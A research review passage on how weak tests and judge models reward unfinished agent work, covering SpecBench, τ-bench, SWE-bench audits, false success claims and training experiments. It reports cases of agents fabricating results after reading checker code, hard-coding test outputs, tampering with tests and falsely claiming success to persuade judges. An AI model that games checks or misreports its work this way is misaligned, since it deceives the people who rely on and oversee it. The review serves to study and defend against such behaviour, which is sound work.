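The simplest way for unfinished work to pass is for the tests to leave out a requirement. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a full specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Held-out tests combine those features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

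Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. In their trend, however, size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

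They call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label overstates what the gap measures. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. An agent that could not build the full system would produce the same gap as one that chose to stop early. The result does show that an agent can pass every test available to it and still be far from finished.

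### Tests written for a single change

Most repository tests come from a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The developer wrote them to check that particular patch, not to distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one.

Yu and colleagues describe a task from Django, a web framework, that required converting a database password to text before passing it to another program. The developer's test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. The tests ran the faulty line, but never with an input that made it fail, so measuring which lines they ran would not have revealed the problem.

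Pull requests can also bundle several changes. In a sample of 384 accepted attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set, Rajan found two tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could get full reward without addressing the reported problem.

### Final states that an idle agent can reach

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Its check compares the database at the end of the conversation with a stored target. In some tasks, company policy forbids what the customer wants, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

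When a task should leave the database unchanged, an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Some tasks also require certain text in the reply, but an agent that outputs all the data it can find passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones. If an agent told the customer that a forbidden refund was on its way but never issued it, a check of the database alone would accept the attempt.

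Yan and colleagues' screening rule, which rejects any task that an empty patch can pass, would remove these tasks. That would be a loss, because agents need to learn when to refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses the airline and retail tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, partly because so many require a refusal. Checks on such tasks must examine the reply as well as the database.

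Checks on output files can be just as shallow. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran them through each task's grader. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations the task asked for had been replaced with "not a number".

### Partial credit for the easy part

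Partial credit can make stopping early worthwhile even when the tests cover every requirement. Suppose each of the twelve modules has its own test and adds 1/12 to the reward. Five modules are easy and incur step penalties of 0.02 each, while the other seven incur 0.10 each. An agent that stops after the easy ones earns 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32. One that converts all twelve earns only 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, because each hard module adds about 0.083 in reward but 0.10 in penalties.

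If the check instead gave a reward of 1 for completing all twelve and 0 for fewer, stopping after five would score −0.10 and finishing would still score 0.20. However, more groups would then fail entirely and provide no training signal.

Zhao and colleagues observed a related problem in an automated search that kept whichever program passed the most visible tests. One attempt at a C compiler produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later attempt just looked up the visible tests' expected outputs in a stored table. The search selected it because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the held-out ones. The search did not update the model's weights, but reinforcement learning with the same score as its reward would favour the same program.

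### Skipped steps and fabricated results

The audits so far examine what a check would accept, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take the shortcuts available to them. The benchmark has four families of tasks, such as processing data or investigating logs, each with six steps. Its software records every command and file access, and a separate grader recomputes the correct results outside the agent's sandbox.

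In one task, the agent had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. The submission checker confirmed that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed, but it never loaded the model. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, the agent described this as prioritising a valid submission under time constraints. The checker accepted the submission, and only a hidden recomputation exposed the fabrication.

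Thaman calls this sequence manipulation, a category that also includes skipping required verification steps and forging completion markers. It was the most common kind of exploit, accounting for 31% of them. Across 13 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, the share of runs with any exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates also include tampering and reading leaked answers, so they don't measure how often models declared success prematurely.

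Thaman also tested a hardened version that verified each step, applied stricter rules to output files, randomised intermediate results and restricted access to files used for grading. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%), so agents had evidently been able to do most of the work without exploits.

Exploit rates rose when the honest work became harder. Thaman enlarged the data and tightened the limits without changing the available shortcuts, and the typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8%, although the second increase is too small to be conclusive on its own. These results are consistent with the stopping inequality, in which a shortcut becomes more attractive as further work takes more effort.

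### Tests that reject correct work

A check can also reject finished work. In February 2026, OpenAI gave this as one of two reasons for no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.

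OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the reference patches or task descriptions, which suggests these were in its training data. The two problems compound each other, because a model that remembers the reference patch can supply a function name it could not have worked out from the task.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard to pass, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task is sound, the flawed ones make up about 16% of the 500 tasks, which is more than the 5–10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. METR found fewer wrong rejections in a small check, where maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch on only 1 of 27 tasks.

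OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Many of these have overly strict tests, but the fault human reviewers chose most often, for 9.4% of the benchmark, was tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

Training sets have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. Models from two companies wrote patches that followed the task description but differed from the reference in some detail, then ran the tests on them. According to the audit, the tests wrongly reject correct work on 1,091 tasks (48%), and models from both companies agreed on 963 of these.

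If a test suite requires a function name that the task doesn't state, an agent that solves the task but uses a different name gets the same zero reward as one that gives up. When one attempt in a group happens to guess the name, the update favours that attempt and counts against the other correct ones. Tests for features the user didn't request teach agents to do more than they were asked.

Stricter tests can reject more correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues' new tests initially depended on details of the reference patch in 53 of 500 tasks, which the team corrected before its main evaluation. When Rajan tried to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the tests written by a language model failed on the reference patch.

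### From a fixed audit to a changing agent

An audit covers a fixed collection of work, but training changes what the agent submits. Rajan's attacker saw the tests and tried to defeat them, whereas an agent in training usually sees neither the hidden tests nor the reference patch. At the start of training, the same suite could therefore accept less wrong work than the audit suggests. It could accept more than the audit suggests by the end if *f* rises as it does in the twelve-module example.

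Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The same verifier therefore had an *f* of 0.32 for the weaker model and 0.83 for the stronger one. Gupta and Joshi warn that fixed audits may understate exploitable errors for this reason, but they say that nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning. Zhang's results suggest that an audit can at least identify the risky tasks, since the problems with the most false acceptances before training also tended to have the most during training.

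Audits of patches also leave out the agent's final message, so they cannot show how often an agent claims success when its work is wrong.

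## How far a claim of completion persuades judge models

A judge model usually reads the agent's final message, so a false claim of success might sway its verdict. Advani measured how often agents claim success after failing and whether judge models detect these false claims.

### False claims among failed attempts

The larger of Advani's two collections contains 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, in which agents from eight model families served simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The agent failed the benchmark's state check in 1,730 of these conversations.

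Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success. "I cannot", or an offer to transfer the customer to a person, counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

| Domain | Attempts | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
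|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

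The second collection comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps for email, payments and shopping. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it stops, and unit tests check the result, so the labels don't depend on wording. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. In 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status, the agent reported success.

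By Advani's counts, these agents reported success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false, while all 454 reports of failure were correct. The agents ran on GPT-4o, LLaMA-3 and other models that are now old, so the rate may not hold for current agents.

### Telling false success from real success

Advani tested five judge models on about 300 τ²-bench attempts, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, real successes and honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and rated its own confidence. Advani tried five prompts. One showed the whole trajectory, one left out the closing message, one left out everything the agent wrote, one added a checklist, and one asked for a turn-by-turn review.

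The measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The highest score from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored slightly below chance when shown the whole trajectory. Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, which the agents never had. With that specification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632.

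For a judge that can only accept or reject, AUROC equals (1 + *J*)/2, so an AUROC of 0.64 means *J* = 0.28. The round of debugging that raises the probability of completion by 0.10 would then add only 0.028 to the expected reward. This *J* applies to attempts that end in a claim of success. A judge would do better across all failures, because admitted failures are easy to recognise. Some false successes are also honest mistakes with a single wrong detail, which may be harder to spot than skipped work.

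### Confident wording and long action sequences

The judges rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, although both groups had failed. When Advani compared these two groups, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, far below chance. For three judges, failure scores averaged 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the closing message used the language of success. Advani concludes that judges treat confident wording as evidence of completion.

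A small experiment gives more direct evidence that a claim of success can itself persuade a judge. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict from failure to success on 11 of the 45 attempts that had explicitly admitted failure, or about a quarter. An agent could therefore get some failed attempts accepted by adding such a claim, without doing any further work.

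Wording is only part of the explanation, though. The best judge still reached only 0.605 when everything the agent wrote was removed. Removing just the closing message helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, barely changed Llama's score and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The judges evidently also had trouble telling from the tool calls and results whether the right changes had been made.

On AppWorld the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, without a closing message, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges taking long, complex sequences as a sign of completion. The evidence for this is weaker because the test set contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no real successes. A perfect judge would have called all 200 attempts failures and scored about 0.5, so a score of 0.54 doesn't show that a judge misses false successes.

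Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 on the same set are more telling, because they mean it rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures. The length of the runs can't be the only reason, because on easy tasks false successes averaged fewer calls than honest failures (23 against 37). They averaged more only on hard tasks (51 against 34).

### Simple classifiers that beat the judges

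Advani also trained classifiers to separate false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. The simplest one weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks that were not in the training data, and a fine-tuned neural network did no better.

If reviewers can check 10% of attempts, one of the word-based classifiers would flag 72% of the false successes for them, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms. It takes about a millisecond per attempt, while a judge takes about four seconds.

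The labels came from phrases in the closing message, so a classifier that reads the same message might relearn the labelling rule. When Advani retrained the classifier without that message, AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. However, the same tasks appeared in that experiment's training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

Other results suggest that the classifiers depend on the setting. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC dropped to about 0.66–0.70. They reached 0.95 on AppWorld, but there they separated false successes from honest failures, so the result doesn't show that they could tell false successes from real ones. The rewritten closing messages evaded a classifier in 10 of 50 cases. An agent trained against such a classifier might learn to avoid the phrases the classifier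 relies on.

### The low rate in telecom

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system independently of the agent. Advani suggests this is why false success accounts for only 3% of failures there. The explanation is plausible, because an agent told that the phone still has no signal would have to contradict direct evidence to claim success.

The labelling method may explain part of the difference. Advani's phrases for claimed success include refunds, bookings and cancellations but nothing specific to phone repairs. A false claim such as "Your data connection should work now" would match none of them and be labelled ambiguous. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, though, the rate would be 21%, less than half the airline rate.

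The type of task is harder to rule out. Advani counts a transfer to a human as honest failure, and an agent whose troubleshooting hasn't worked may be more likely to transfer the case than one that has just changed a booking. Telecom agents also failed only about half as often, so their failures may be of a different kind. Advani treats independent verification as a hypothesis because the evidence is 15 false successes in a single domain. Running the same telecom tasks with customers who cannot check the result would test it.

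### Final message, trajectory or live system

Xu and colleagues gave judges the task, the files and varying amounts of the record, then asked whether the agent's report misrepresented its work. The agents were small open models, and many of their tasks were impossible because the environment blocked a needed file or source.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.76–0.79 as a judge when given only the final answer and 0.81–0.84 when given the full trajectory. GPT-4o-mini gained little or nothing from the full trajectory, and its score fell from 0.79 to 0.72 for one of the three agent models. Xu and colleagues suggest that tool errors and abandoned drafts distract the judge.

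These scores are well above those in Advani's study, perhaps because the judges had an easier task. They assessed the report itself, and many of the faithful reports admitted failure, which a judge can recognise from the wording.

An agent's reasoning does not always mislead a judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and left Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 84.0%. Adding more screenshots generally helped more than adding reasoning. Four judge models gained 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points when they saw 48 screenshots from the attempt instead of only the last one.

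A judge model can sometimes recognise a false claim of completion from the final images alone. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that control robots, a fresh judge saw only the final frames that the agent had already received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. The recognition rates don't measure how often the same judge would reject finished work.

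Screenshots can leave out evidence that a judge needs. *OpenComputer* (2026) scored 120 attempts at computer tasks in two ways, using the same checklists. A program that inspected the state of the applications agreed with human reviewers on 113 attempts, while a judge that read screenshots agreed on 95. The judge had to infer the contents of logs and intermediate files that the screenshots didn't show.

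Judges can also query the live system themselves. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AJ-Bench* that this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13, to 0.72.

### Precision on web, computer and phone tasks

Precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, is an important measure for a judge that filters training data or supplies rewards. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 attempts at web tasks and tested 12 judges against the labels. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had 83.8% precision but accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

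Some errors show how a judge can adopt the agent's account. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then said in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and accepted the attempt. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

A successor benchmark, *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), tests newer judges on longer tasks. People wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. When the instructions in a pair are swapped, each recording still looks complete but doesn't satisfy its new instruction. In one recording, the finished design contains a pentagon where the instruction specified a triangle.

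The table gives results on the harder of the two evaluation sets, which contains 227 successes and 301 failures. Precision is calculated from those counts and the judges' error rates, which include unusable verdicts. Judges with tools could search the recording but not the live system.

| Judge | False acceptance rate *f* | True acceptance rate *t* | *J* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 10.0% | 71.8% | 0.62 | 84% |
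| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 10.3% | 65.6% | 0.55 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 24.6% | 76.7% | 0.52 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 19.3% | 56.4% | 0.37 | 69% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 38.5% | 93.8% | 0.55 | 65% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B have the same *J*, but Qwen accepts almost four times as many of the failures. The two judges would give a similar training signal if their errors were random, but an agent that can reproduce the errors has far more to exploit with Qwen.

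When Lù and colleagues also withheld the instructions from Qwen 3.6 27B, it judged 98.9% of the recordings successful. A tidy, finished-looking workflow is persuasive even with no agent to describe it. But the recordings contain no closing claims, and the harder set consists of items that three other models often misjudged. GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6% across successes and failures on the easier set, compared with 80.9% on the harder one.

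Precision also varies between judge models on phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports 80.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 86.9% for GPT-5-mini and 93.7% for GPT-5.2 on AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks it covers. Across all six, the researchers examined attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen, 71 of 78 such errors were false acceptances, and partly completed work was one of the two most common causes. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were false rejections.

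### Mathematics answers

Judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers when there is no trajectory to read. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so *J* was about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Judges sometimes approve answers that are meaningless text.

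The tendency isn't universal. Gupta and Joshi also describe a specialised mathematics model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer might try to remove such errors by having several judges vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this approach with nine models from seven families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

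If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

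Other panels were also worth fewer independent votes than they had judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, estimates 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a different family helps more than adding another prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

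None of these three studies used agent trajectories, so their exact numbers may not carry over. The phone study did test voting on agent trajectories, combining six judging methods, all run on GPT-5-mini. Accepting an attempt when at least three methods approved gave 90.0% precision and recognised 93.3% of successes. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but recognised only 67.4% of successes. Based on the study's totals, *f* fell from about 12% to 4%, and *J* fell from about 0.82 to 0.64.

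Querying one judge repeatedly, as the BlueLM-GUI training system does, mainly removes errors that vary between queries. If a false claim persuades the judge every time, a majority vote will accept it.

### When the judge's score becomes the reward

Almost all these studies, like the audits of test suites, examine attempts that agents had already made, and they use judges to monitor agents rather than to provide reward. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it is given, so a rate measured on one agent may not apply to another.

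The judges' preference for false claims over honest failures would matter most on tasks that the agent cannot yet complete. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, and the agent admits failure in four and falsely claims success in the other four. If the reward were the judge's completion score, and that score were 0.3 higher for each false claim than for each admission, GRPO would give each false claim an advantage of +1 and each admission an advantage of −1. A perfect judge would score all eight attempts the same, so the group would provide no training signal.

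That calculation assumes the judge's preference stays the same throughout training, which these studies didn't test. Gupta and Joshi list training with judges of long agent tasks as an open problem, although *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* trained a phone agent with rewards from three different judges.

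## What agents learn when trained on weak checks

An audit shows which outputs a check accepts, but not whether a model will learn to produce them during training. Training experiments test this by comparing the reward with a second, trusted measure that isn't used to update the model. The most tightly controlled experiments use tasks that require a single answer rather than a long series of steps, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents declaring success too early.

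### Errors that a model can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program compared each result with the correct answer, and the researchers added one kind of error at a time to its verdicts. The table shows the share of 500 new problems answered correctly after training. Before training, that share was about 21% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 16% for OLMo3-7B.

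| Error in the check | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

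With random errors, Qwen scored 1.5 to 3.4 points lower and OLMo 6.1 to 13.5 points lower, which fits the slower learning that Rad and colleagues predict at *J* = 0.5. Errors that the model could trigger by what it wrote did more damage. When the check accepted near misses, *f* rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so rewards within each group barely differed, the model had little signal to learn from, and accuracy stalled.

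The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly calculated correctly. With "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. Training reinforced the whole answer, including the fabricated result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would have received from a perfect check. A positive value means these answers tend to be better than the rest of their group. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger, and describe four of the runs in detail.

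| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The common phrase that went with wrong answers came to dominate the model's outputs and ruined the model. The rarer phrase went with wrong answers to a similar degree but did little harm, because the model learned to answer correctly without it. Both phrases that went with correct answers led to a plateau.

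Gupta and Joshi say that the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, which explains why "let me verify" did less harm than "reason step by". But the sign of this product matters more than its size. Common triggers caused a collapse when they went with wrong answers and a plateau when they went with correct ones. "To the result" did much less damage than "reason step by", although its product is about twice as large in magnitude (0.033 against −0.017).

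A model also has to produce the trigger during training to learn to exploit it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. Exploitation also depends on how reliably the trigger earns the reward. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the trigger, probably because a model that solves most of the problems earns more from correct answers than from a trigger that works half the time.

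The false acceptance rate before training did not predict which checks would be harmful to train on. Egashira and colleagues took a check that wrongly accepted near misses and narrowed it so that the only near misses it accepted were too high, or were too low. The narrower check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the original, yet training on it ended with worse results, especially for OLMo.

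The main results held across three repeated runs and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Using the correct check on every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

### A closing claim as a trigger

A closing claim of success could act as a trigger in the same way for a judge model that scores agents, and every agent can already make such a claim. This is an inference from the arithmetic experiments, which involved no agents or closing reports.

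In Advani's AppWorld data, about four in five final reports claimed success, so the trigger is far more common than any of the phrases in the table. Some of those claims were true, and every report of failure was correct. If the same holds among attempts at a single task, claims of success have a positive conditional advantage. A judge that accepted every claim would then be more likely to cause a plateau than a collapse. Once the agent always claimed success, every attempt would earn full reward and the agent would stop improving at the task.

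Real judges don't accept every claim. Rewriting an admission of failure as a claim of success changed the verdict in only about a quarter of Advani's cases, and the arithmetic models ignored a trigger that worked half the time, though they could get more reward by answering correctly. Suppose an agent completes a hard task 10% of the time, and the judge accepts all real successes, a quarter of false claims and no admitted failures. An agent that admits its failures gets an average reward of 0.10, and one that always claims success gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325. An agent that skips the work and claims success gets 0.25, so doing the work adds only 0.075. If the step penalties for doing the work exceed 0.075, the agent gets more reward by skipping it.

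*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model as a world model, which predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions. A judge scored the predictions against a rubric, and the model learned to raise its scores by inserting claims of success such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The model was imitating software rather than reporting on its own work, so the result shows that training can produce such claims, but not that an agent would stop early.

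Gupta and Joshi cite two cases in which models trained on mathematics stopped trying to solve the problems. In one, the judge could be fooled by openings that sound like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In the other, five of ten training runs against a pass/fail judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the pattern became fixed within about 170 steps.

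### Models that did not exploit the check

Weak checks do not always do this much harm. Zhang trained a small model on the original MBPP tests, which accept many programs that stricter tests reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. False acceptance did not grow over 800 training steps. A plausible reason is that each problem's tests miss something different, so no single habit earns the reward across problems.

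Deliberately planted weaknesses can also go unused. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from adding a particular string as a comment to altering the check's inputs. Each kind has its own exploitable check, and a secure check measures real success. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways, including over several turns with feedback. The models learned to exploit the checks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checks' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were genuine but faulty solutions that passed because the tests were incomplete.

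The result may depend on the model family. EleutherAI fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Both models found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. The reward depended on whether the test passed, while a separate program checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle. Of eight models trained this way, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the others improved at the real task. When the 3B model cheated, it changed the puzzle's target number to match an expression it could already compute. This is tampering, but it has something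 in common with premature completion, because the model redefined the task to fit the work it had done.

Khalifa and colleagues took the six models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90% and their real performance collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. Developers often build training data the same way, by keeping attempts that pass a check. If that check accepts unfinished work, then even before a new model's own reinforcement learning begins, the data could teach it to stop early, although the experiment tested only tampering.

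These mild results offer limited reassurance about early stopping. Most of the planted exploits were hard to find, and a model cannot learn an exploit it never tries. A model doesn't have to discover how to stop early, and the agents that Sin and colleagues studied already did it before training. Zhang's result is more relevant, because the fault there was missing test coverage. But leaving one case out of a few lines of code saves almost no effort, much less than skipping seven modules, so the model had little to gain from it.

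### Easy tests and incomplete specifications

Two experiments come closer to the twelve-module task, because their checks missed part of what the user wanted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for short Python problems and then write code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of those tests it passed.

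Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that were too easy. For example, it could choose cases that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program would pass. In ten runs, the measured reward was high but the code did badly on held-out tests. The model learned this because the reward for passing code also reinforced the earlier choice of tests. GRPO also reinforces earlier choices this way, since it gives one advantage to the whole trajectory.

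Farquhar and colleagues propose an alternative in which each step receives credit only for its own reward, so easy tests bring no benefit later. Models trained this way earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. The method does not prevent exploits that need only one step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. The researchers also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, because otherwise it was already too good at the problems. They acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

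Fu reports similar behaviour in coding agents, which write a few easy tests and stop once those pass. In the *MONA* experiment, the model's own tests set its reward, whereas a coding agent scored by hidden tests gains nothing directly from writing easy ones.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input, but it can still accept unfinished work if the specification leaves something out. One task required only that the result not be negative, and a program that always returned zero passed. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the model only had to call it.

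The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, while the programs shrank to a few stock patterns. Tan closely examined only five of these tasks, so how much of the gain came from such shortcuts is unknown. In a second run, on 1,149 tasks selected for sounder specifications, the reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. This selection also removed easy tasks and used more varied sources, so the difference between the runs overstates the effect of the shortcuts.

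The model could not decide how long to work in either experiment. The experiments show that a model can learn to do only the part of a task that a check covers, but they don't show that an agent will learn to end a long attempt once that part is done.

### Early stopping without a weak check

Agents can learn to stop too soon even when the check is sound. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to carry out tasks on websites. Their method kept only the successful attempts and made the model more likely to repeat them. They compared limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per attempt in WebArena, a set of simulated websites where most tasks take around six steps.

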